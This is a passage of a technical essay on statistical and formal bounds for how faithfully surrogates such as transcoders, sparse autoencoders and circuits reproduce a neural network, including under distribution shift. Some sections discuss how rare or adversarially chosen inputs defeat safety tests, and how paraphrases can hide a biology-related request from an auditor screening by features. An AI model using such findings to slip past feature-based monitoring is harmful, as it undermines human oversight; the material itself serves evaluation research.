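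The model-compression surrogate is a network trained on part of the data, then adjusted by a small correction fitted to the rest. The correction takes about 40 bytes to store, and the bound depends on this length, just as the bound for a decision tree depends on the number of bits used to describe the tree. The PAC-Bayes surrogate draws its weights at random from normal distributions each time it runs. Its bound depends on how far training moved those distributions from the ones the engineer fixed beforehand.

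| Surrogate | 99% bound on the source network's error, MNIST | Same bound, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Best of the other chosen subsets | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Source network's measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Random guessing among ten classes has a 90% error rate, so the weakest CIFAR10 bound is almost worthless. Bazinet and colleagues found only two earlier kinds of bound that apply to an unmodified network of this sort. One gave bounds of 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR10, and the other gave bounds far above 100%.

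The random subset did best because its surrogate needs no correction. That surrogate has the same design as the source network and is no easier to interpret, so it helps to certify the source but not to understand it.

A small number of fresh labels would give an even tighter bound. The ResNet18 has a test error of 5.84%, so it would typically misclassify about six of 100 newly labelled photographs. The direct 99% bound would then be 14%, lower than the 17.4% obtained through the surrogate. On MNIST, about 600 new labels would give a tighter bound than the surrogate. The method is therefore most useful to someone who can't obtain even that many labels, or who receives a finished network whose developers used every label for training.

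A surrogate can also learn to imitate the source on the unlabelled inputs, which should reduce disagreement. The union bound must then cover every possible surrogate in both terms of the inequality, so the surrogate's length counts twice in the bound. Bazinet and colleagues did this for the two review classifiers, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with surrogates whose trained part takes about two kilobytes. They measured error with the Huber loss, which limits the effect of large errors and is at most 0.18 here. DistilBERT's test loss was 0.012 and its bound was 0.059. GPT-2's test loss was slightly lower, at 0.010, but its bound was 0.152, close to the maximum.

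In the quantisation experiment, the original models and even their smaller copies were too large to have certified error rates. The disagreement bound still limits the difference between a copy's error rate and the original's. A 4-bit copy with a 2% bound is wrong at most two percentage points more often than the original, so a company that knows the original's error rate can switch to the copy without labelling any data. The 8-bit copies made without further training had the lowest bounds, and full 2-bit quantisation greatly reduced performance.

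*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes a simpler way to estimate error without labels. The method trains two networks on the same data, with different random starting points or data orders, and uses their disagreement rate on fresh unlabelled inputs as the estimate. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, this rate was close to the networks' error rate, but the match is only an empirical regularity. Two networks with the same error rate e can disagree on any fraction of inputs from 0 to 2e, so a measured disagreement rate p implies only that e is at least p/2, whereas an engineer would usually want an upper bound on the error.

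### Why the CIFAR10 bounds are loose

Bazinet and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images that remained after removing a validation set. This makes 10,800 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR10. For two of the surrogates, their results allow a breakdown of the CIFAR10 bound:

| Surrogate | Surrogate's test error | Surrogate's certified error | Added for disagreement | Bound on the source network |
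|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compression | 14.95% | 20.15% | 14.91% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 11.33% | 14.04% | 14.09% | 28.13% |

With 9,000 inputs, a 99% disagreement bound of 14.9% corresponds to an observed rate of about 14.1%, so nearly all of the disagreement term reflects real differences between the two networks. Unlimited unlabelled data would lower the model-compression bound only from 35.1% to about 34.2%.

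The inequality also counts many of the surrogate's mistakes twice. If the surrogate is wrong on a photograph and the source network is right, that photograph adds to both the surrogate's error rate and the disagreement rate. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two error rates, so the bound is at least twice the surrogate's error rate minus the source's. For the model-compression surrogate this minimum is 2 × 14.95 − 5.84, or 24.1%, and for the PAC-Bayes surrogate it is 16.8%. A tight bound needs a surrogate nearly as accurate as the source. The MNIST bounds are much better because the same two surrogates err on less than 1% of digits there.

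In a separate experiment on MNIST, Bazinet and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled images from 108 to 10,800. Below 1,000 the bound varied a lot between runs, and above 1,000 it improved only slightly, so they suggest using 1,000 to 2,000. That range is sensible for a surrogate that disagrees often, but one that rarely disagrees benefits from more images. At an observed disagreement rate of 1%, the 99%-confidence upper bound is about 2% with 1,000 images and 1.25% with 10,800.

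### Harmless and dangerous disagreements

The disagreement rate weights all disagreements equally. Suppose a network sorts loan applications into "approve", "refer to a person" and "reject", and an auditor is worried about improper approvals. On 10,000 test applications, surrogate A disagrees with the network 100 times, and each time one refers an application that the other rejects. Surrogate B disagrees only ten times, but each time the network approves an application that B rejects. B has the lower disagreement rate, but all its disagreements are possible improper approvals.

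The auditor can fix this by counting only cases in which the network approves and the surrogate doesn't, much as Khmelnitsky and colleagues count only one kind of mismatch. The 95% bound on this kind of disagreement is 0.03% for A and 0.17% for B, which reverses their order. The auditor has to choose which disagreements to count before seeing the results, and must be able to recognise them from the two outputs. If the dangerous cases are those in which the network is wrong and the surrogate is right, the auditor needs labels again to recognise them.

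### The same output from a different mechanism

Interpretability researchers usually want to know how a network computes its answers, which a low disagreement rate can't establish. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example. The original model computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on this model normally finds the same neurons. But when a single data point, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that activates on this point and produces its answer directly. Training rewards using few features, and this one replaces three.

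The transcoder's answer is still correct, but the original network gives the repeated point no special treatment. If the third input falls slightly, only the third output of the original changes, while the transcoder's memorised feature lowers all three outputs. Test inputs from the same source would rarely land close to the repeated point without matching it exactly, so the disagreement rate could stay low. Olah removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match how each output of the original responds to small changes in each input. He presents the work as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

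Researchers sometimes use agreement figures to support claims about mechanisms anyway. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looks for circuits in language models of four sizes and finds no circuits of the type it calls extractive in the smallest model. The transcoder replacement for that model matches the original's top token 98.7% of the time, and the paper concludes that poor transcoder quality can't explain the missing circuits. It used 50 prompts for each stage of the task. If the 98.7% is 148 matches out of 150 prompts, the 95% bound on disagreement is about 4%. That is good evidence that the transcoders keep most of the information that determines the next token. But a transcoder could produce the same token through a different mechanism, as Olah's does, so the original model may still contain an extractive circuit that the transcoders don't show.

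*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises a similar doubt about circuits taken from language models with mostly zero weights, like those that Gao and colleagues trained. Pruning looks for a small set of the model's parts that performs a task well. Earlier work found that similar searches can succeed on vision tasks even in networks with random weights, so a circuit's good performance alone doesn't show that the trained model uses it.

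The wrong candidate can also get the better agreement score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied circuits as surrogates for whole language models. To run a circuit alone, a researcher replaces the signals on every other connection with signals from other prompts, averages or zeros. The usual faithfulness score is based on the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the intact model's. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and checked whether the one with the better score also matched the intact model's answer more often on 100 new prompts, with signals from other prompts as the replacements.

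Four automated search methods produced the circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuit with worse behaviour got the better score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. Most of these errors were small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points of agreement. Some may be due to chance, since each set had only 100 prompts. KL divergence and answer agreement also measure different things, so they won't always rank circuits the same way. The errors were larger when the replacement signals were zeros. On a task about comparing years, with circuits made by editing a published one, the worse circuit got the better score in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 25 points.

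Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replaced signals, which change the inputs that the circuit's remaining parts receive. They selected 100 of these rankings and corrected 96 by restoring some of the intact model's signals, without changing either circuit. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, which gave each ranking many chances to flip, but counted a set only if it also worked on prompts outside the search. A bound on a circuit's disagreement rate therefore applies to one way of replacing the other signals and may not hold for another.

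Their results also include a more direct sign that agreement can't identify a mechanism. On six of ten benchmark tasks with known true circuits, one search method, EAP-IG, returned 30 different circuits of the same size as the true one, and these matched the intact model's answers 100% of the time on average. At most one of the 30 can be exactly the true circuit, although many may differ from it only in connections that hardly matter. More test prompts would lower the disagreement bound for every circuit that continued to match, but would not show which one the model uses.

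*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs is a behavioural test, so it can only distinguish explanations that predict different behaviour. It compares a replacement model to a model organism, which biologists study in place of another species. It treats an attribution graph as only a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the original model. In one such test, researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and inserted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

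The binomial bound can also cover tests that intervene on the source network. In each trial, a tester draws a prompt and an intervention at random, predicts the result from the surrogate, and carries out the intervention on the source network to check the prediction. If all 300 predictions in a test are correct, the rate of wrong predictions is at most 1% with 95% confidence, for prompts and interventions drawn in the same way.

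## Why the bound holds only for the distribution that was sampled

The exact binomial bound limits p, the probability of disagreement on an input drawn from the test distribution D. In the proof for a clean test, each input produces a disagreement with probability p because it is drawn from D, so n independent draws all produce agreement with probability (1 − p)^n. Inputs from another distribution, D′, can produce disagreements at a different rate, p′. The test contains no draws from D′, so the proof puts no limit on p′.

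Suppose f and g disagree exactly when the input contains a certain pattern, which has probability one in a billion under D. A test of a million inputs misses the pattern 99.9% of the time, and the tester then reports a 95% upper bound of 0.0003%. That bound is correct, since the true rate under D is 3,000 times lower. But if a user's software puts the pattern into every request, f and g will disagree on every call.

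Kaur generalizes this example. If harmful outputs occur only in some region of inputs, test inputs may almost never fall in that region while users' inputs almost always do. A test that finds no harmful outputs therefore puts no upper bound on their rate in use unless the tester assumes some link between the two distributions.

Kaur also measured how different two such distributions can be, by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on word use, the average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks, compared with 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A measure based on a neural network's representation of each text gave nearly the same figures. Kaur points out that the real queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble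 the requests that attackers send. Kaur knows of no large published collection of such requests.

### Carrying a bound over to other inputs

A tester who can limit how far D′ differs from D can also limit p′. Suppose that no input is more than W times as likely in use as in testing, so that D′(x) ≤ W · D(x) for every x. Adding up the probabilities of the inputs on which f and g disagree gives

p′ = Σ D′(x) ≤ W Σ D(x) = W p,

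where both sums run over those inputs. If W is 10, a 95% bound of 0.03% on p becomes a 95% bound of 0.3% on p′. The ratio D′(x)/D(x) also serves as the weight in importance sampling, but here the tester needs only its largest value.

If users send even one input that D cannot produce, W is infinite and this bound fails. A different measure of shift, the total variation distance, still works. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same set of inputs:

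TV = max |D′(A) − D(A)|, over all sets of inputs A.

The inputs on which f and g disagree form one such set, so

p′ ≤ p + TV.

Which bound is better depends on the kind of shift. Suppose the test inputs are 99% English and 1% German, users send 90% English and 10% German, and the distribution of texts within each language is the same. German inputs are ten times as common in use, so W is 10, while TV is 9%. After 10,000 tests with no disagreement, the first bound is 0.3% and the second is 9.03%. Now suppose that users' inputs match the tests except for 0.1% in a language that the tests never included. W is infinite, so the first bound gives no limit, but TV is 0.1% and the second bound is 0.13%.

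The tester can combine the two. If the ratio stays below W except on inputs that make up a share η of use, then p′ ≤ W p + η. If use contains ten times as much German as the sample and 0.1% of inputs are in a new language, the bound is 0.4%.

| Limit on the shift | 95% bound on p′ after 10,000 clean tests | After 1 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| W = 10 | 0.3% | 0.003% |
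| W = 1,000 | 30% | 0.3% |
| TV = 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.1003% |
| TV = 9% | 9.03% | 9.0003% |

More testing lowers the W bound in proportion, but it cannot bring the TV bound below TV. For the user who always sends the one-in-a-billion pattern, W is a billion and TV is almost 1, so neither method gives a bound below 100%. Without further information, the tester can't improve on either bound, because the disagreements may lie on the inputs that became more common.

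### Justifying the limit

Running f and g on test inputs gives no information about W or TV. Comparing a sample of test inputs with a sample of inputs from use can show that the shift is large but not that it is small. Suppose each sample contains 10,000 passages, drawn from so many possible passages that repeats almost never happen. The two samples will almost certainly have no passage in common, whether D and D′ are identical or don't overlap at all.

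A tester can look for patterns by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If its accuracy on fresh inputs from an even mix is a, TV is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 80% implies a TV of at least 60%. Accuracy no better than chance does not show that TV is small, because the classifier may have missed the difference. When TV is 0.1%, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.05% of the time, and detecting such a small advantage takes millions of inputs. Yet a TV of 0.1% is enough to raise a bound of 0.03% more than fourfold.

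The limit therefore has to come from knowledge of how the inputs arise. In the example with two languages, a company can count how much German its users send, but W = 10 also requires that its users' German text be of the same kind as the German test inputs, which is harder to check. Drawing the test inputs from recent requests removes much of the problem, because the company then only has to make assumptions about what has changed since those requests arrived.

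The same condition applies to more elaborate certificates. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a language model's internal vector at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and use the altered model to bound the original's average loss. They cap the loss so that it varies within a range of width Δ. Apart from terms for sampling error, their bound adds three quantities measured on fresh text:

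- the altered model's loss, when it may use only a pool of features collected earlier on separate text
- the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes
- Δ times the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate the third quantity from randomly chosen chunks of a dataset, which the proof treats as independent draws from one distribution. The quantity therefore measures only how often features outside the pool appear in that dataset. If users write in another language, nearly every input might need such a feature, and the certificate would not change. An engineer could still count these inputs during use, as a warning that the certificate no longer applies.

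### How surrogates behave on unfamiliar inputs

In practice, surrogates become less faithful away from the data used to build them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second attention layer, in one case by keeping only a few directions of the vectors that determine which earlier symbols the model attends to. They compared the simplified and original models on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

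With four directions out of 32, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on new strings whose bracket structure had appeared in training. On strings with new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often differed from it. Each test set had 20,000 strings, so sampling error can't explain the gap. An upper bound on disagreement computed from the familiar structures would have held for other strings with those structures, but it would have been far too low for strings with new ones.

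Another simplification, which uses no data, made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring symbol. It matched the original on every test set except the strings with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. The original got about 75% of those brackets right. An engineer relying on this surrogate would have overestimated how well the network handles deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they took models trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps varied by type of prediction. They suggest that simplified models fail most where a prediction depends on one particular earlier symbol, as in bracket matching, and less where many nearby clues point to the same answer.

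Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer an explanation for sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A network's internal vectors h mostly vary along a limited number of directions, and the surrogate learns to reconstruct those directions from its training data. When the inputs change, the network uses different directions, which the surrogate reconstructs poorly. Lim and colleagues describe the directions by the matrix M, the average of h hᵀ over the inputs, and prove that

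distance between the old and new sets of directions ≤ (2/γ) ‖M′ − M‖.

M′ is the matrix for the new inputs, and γ measures how clearly the main directions under the old inputs stand out from the rest. They also prove that the extra reconstruction error grows with the square of this distance.

Like the W and TV bounds, this one requires a limit on the shift, but a tester can estimate M′ from unlabelled inputs. The result is weaker because it limits an average error in reconstructing internal vectors, which doesn't translate directly into a disagreement rate. A pattern that occurs once in a million inputs would also usually have almost no effect on M′.

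Lim and colleagues also repair the surrogate by rotating its output directions to match the new ones and then refitting them. They report that the repaired surrogates were at least as faithful as fully retrained ones. But a repaired surrogate is a new g, so it needs a new test.

*Position* (2026) recommends testing explanations on shifted inputs chosen so that the supposed mechanism still applies but rival shortcuts fail. A bound from such a test would still hold only for those inputs.

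### Shift caused by the surrogate

A surrogate's outputs can change its later inputs. When a language model writes a text, each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next. If g writes in place of f, one token that differs from f's choice leaves g continuing a text that f would not have written.

Suppose that both models always choose their top-ranked token. Let p_t be the probability that they choose different tokens at step t when both read the text that f has written so far. Until the first difference, the two texts are identical, so the first difference must be a disagreement on f's own text. By the union bound, the chance that the texts differ anywhere in T steps is at most

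p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T = T × (average per-step rate on f's own texts).

With a per-step disagreement rate of 0.03%, the union bound on the probability of at least one disagreement is 30% over 1,000 tokens and reaches 100% after about 3,300. If disagreements at different steps were independent, the probability over 1,000 tokens would be 26%, so the union bound is only slightly loose here. For the replacement model with 50% agreement that Barez and colleagues cite, the bound reaches 100% at the second token.

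The per-step disagreement rate must be measured on texts that f wrote, because a rate measured on web pages would apply to a different distribution. If the models sample their tokens, the same formula works with half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities in place of the disagreement rate. The result then bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of texts that f and g write.

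Checking whole texts avoids multiplying the bound by T. The tester has f write 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens from independent prompts, then runs g once over each text to get its prediction at every position. If g's top token matches f's choice at every position, then with 95% confidence g would differ from f on at most 0.03% of such texts. Checking one random position in each text would have bounded this share only at 30%.

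Neither test shows what g does after its first difference from f, because g is then reading text that f never produced. If the per-step rate is 0.03% at every step, then on average g writes at most 0.0003 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000), or about 150, of its 1,000 tokens from the first difference onwards.

Errors build up in a similar way inside a single run of a replacement model, where the surrogate for one layer changes the vectors that later layers receive. The "error-propagating" protocol in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* measures this effect. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trained transcoders on vectors from an unmodified image classifier, then replaced the classifier's own vectors for the image patches. Replacing only the last two layers changed 2.5% of predictions, while replacing all twelve changed 35.2%. Some of the difference may be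 because the early layers are harder to imitate.

The replacement model in *DifFRACT*, an image generator, has both kinds of repetition. It substitutes transcoders for 32 MLPs and runs four times to produce each image, so errors can enter at 128 points. Its images kept the layout, objects and style of the originals and differed mainly in fine details such as textures and sharp edges. Compounding errors therefore need not ruin the output, but measuring their effect requires testing the complete process.

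### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. Even with random sampling, if f and g disagree on one input in a million under D, an attacker who can run both models on 3 million independent draws from D has a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. At a thousand inputs per second this takes 50 minutes, and the attacker can then send that input as often as they like. A low disagreement rate only makes the search longer, and an attacker with a better method than random sampling may need far fewer attempts.

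Ladner and Althoff studied a milder attack, in which the input keeps its meaning. They took sentences from Wikipedia and chose a word in each that has many dictionary senses. They replaced one earlier word with a synonym, replaced all the earlier content words, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. For each sentence, they recorded the network's internal vectors at the chosen word and drew the smallest box containing them all. They then searched the box for the point where the surrogate's 20 most active features differed most from those for the original sentence.

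The overlap in the table is the number of features the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct features that appear in either list. Each figure is an average over the network's layers.

| Network and surrogate | One word replaced | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
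| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that the lists share about 11 of 20 features, and 0.13 means fewer than five. In one example, the input was a question about how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features concerned biology, and the search found a point in the box where all four were off the list. An auditor who screens requests by reading these features could have missed what the request was about.

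These results don't measure disagreement between the surrogate and the network. The network may respond differently to the paraphrase, in which case a faithful surrogate should change too. The search also allows any point in the box, including points that no real sentence produces, so actual paraphrases may reduce the overlap less. But the search can miss the worst point, so the true minimum overlap within the box may be lower than the one it found.

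### Bounds over every input in a region

Formal verification can cover every point in such a box, whatever distribution the inputs come from. Ladner and Althoff used it to bound the largest difference, in any coordinate, between the surrogate's output and the vector it is meant to reproduce. The verifier passes the whole box through both computations at once. At each layer it calculates a set that must contain every possible result, and the final set gives an upper bound on the difference. An attack that searches for a large difference gives a lower bound, so the maximum lies between the two.

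For the Llama 3.2 1B autoencoder at layer 1, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 with one word replaced, and 0.19 and 1.9 with the sentence rephrased. In GPT-2, the gap was generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders, and it grew in later layers. The lower bounds grew there too, so the surrogates for those layers really are less faithful. Ladner and Althoff doubt that they support meaningful interpretations.

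Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set that the verifier calculates reduced the certified bound by about 90%. This verification-aware training also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but accuracy on the original sentences fell somewhat.

The gap is still large. In tests of different penalty strengths, the default setting gave a median certified bound of about 50, although the boxes had a median radius of only 0.69. A quarter of the sentences had bounds above 870. Of the 20 most active features, the verifier could guarantee only two or three a place on the list throughout a box. The benefit of training also depends on the size of the box. With a fixed radius of 0.1, training lowered the median bound from 320 to 95, but with a radius of 0.01 it raised the median from 11 to 30.

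Ladner and Althoff attribute the small number of guaranteed features partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. A surrogate that is faithful to such a network cannot also be stable under paraphrase.

The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from the vectors of the paraphrases they generated. To verify the whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the box for the next. At layer 6, the boxes are about five times too small for this. The results don't yet bound how often the complete replacement model would choose a different token.

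Each certificate covers only the box around one sentence, so generalising to new sentences again requires sampling. Ladner and Althoff tested 200 sentences. By the rule for the largest gap in a sample, at most 1.5% of sentences from the same source have a certified bound above the largest of the 200, with 95% confidence. For the retrained autoencoder, that largest bound was 51,200, which is too large for this guarantee to be useful in practice.

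### Circuits with provable guarantees

Verification can also cover a complete model if the model is small. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits in image classifiers by removing components one at a time. They join a copy of the remaining circuit to the full network so that both receive the same image, and a verifier checks that the two outputs stay within a tolerance of each other for every image in a region around the examples. A component stays out only if this check succeeds.

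They compared these circuits with circuits that the same search found when it checked only sampled images. For each dataset, they built 100 circuits of each kind and used the verifier to count how many stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Dataset | Sampled check: circuits that held throughout the region | Average time, sampled check | Average time, verified check |
|---|---|---|---|
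| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits held throughout the region, because the search requires it. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 19.2 components, only slightly more than the 16.5 of the others. Agreement on sampled images was therefore poor evidence of agreement at every nearby point, even though the circuits and regions were small.

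Hadad and colleagues applied the same method to the values that replace the removed components. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements stayed faithful when the replacements could be any values the network produces within the region. The verified circuits again always did, so their guarantee covers that whole range of values. The main obstacle is that current verifiers can't handle the largest networks.

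*Certified Circuits*, which repeats the search under random deletions, gives a different kind of guarantee, about the examples that researchers use to find a circuit. If each run deletes an example with probability d and the search selects a component in more than a share τ of runs, that component would, with high confidence, stay in the circuit after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

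r = ln(1.5 − τ)/ln d, rounded down.

With d = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4, so the guarantee allows at most four changes to the set of examples. If researchers found a circuit from photographs of crocodiles and then switched to cartoons, they would replace every example in the set, far more than four. The guarantee also concerns only which components belong to the circuit, and doesn't limit how often the circuit disagrees with the network on new inputs. In experiments, the circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on four sets of unusual images, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.
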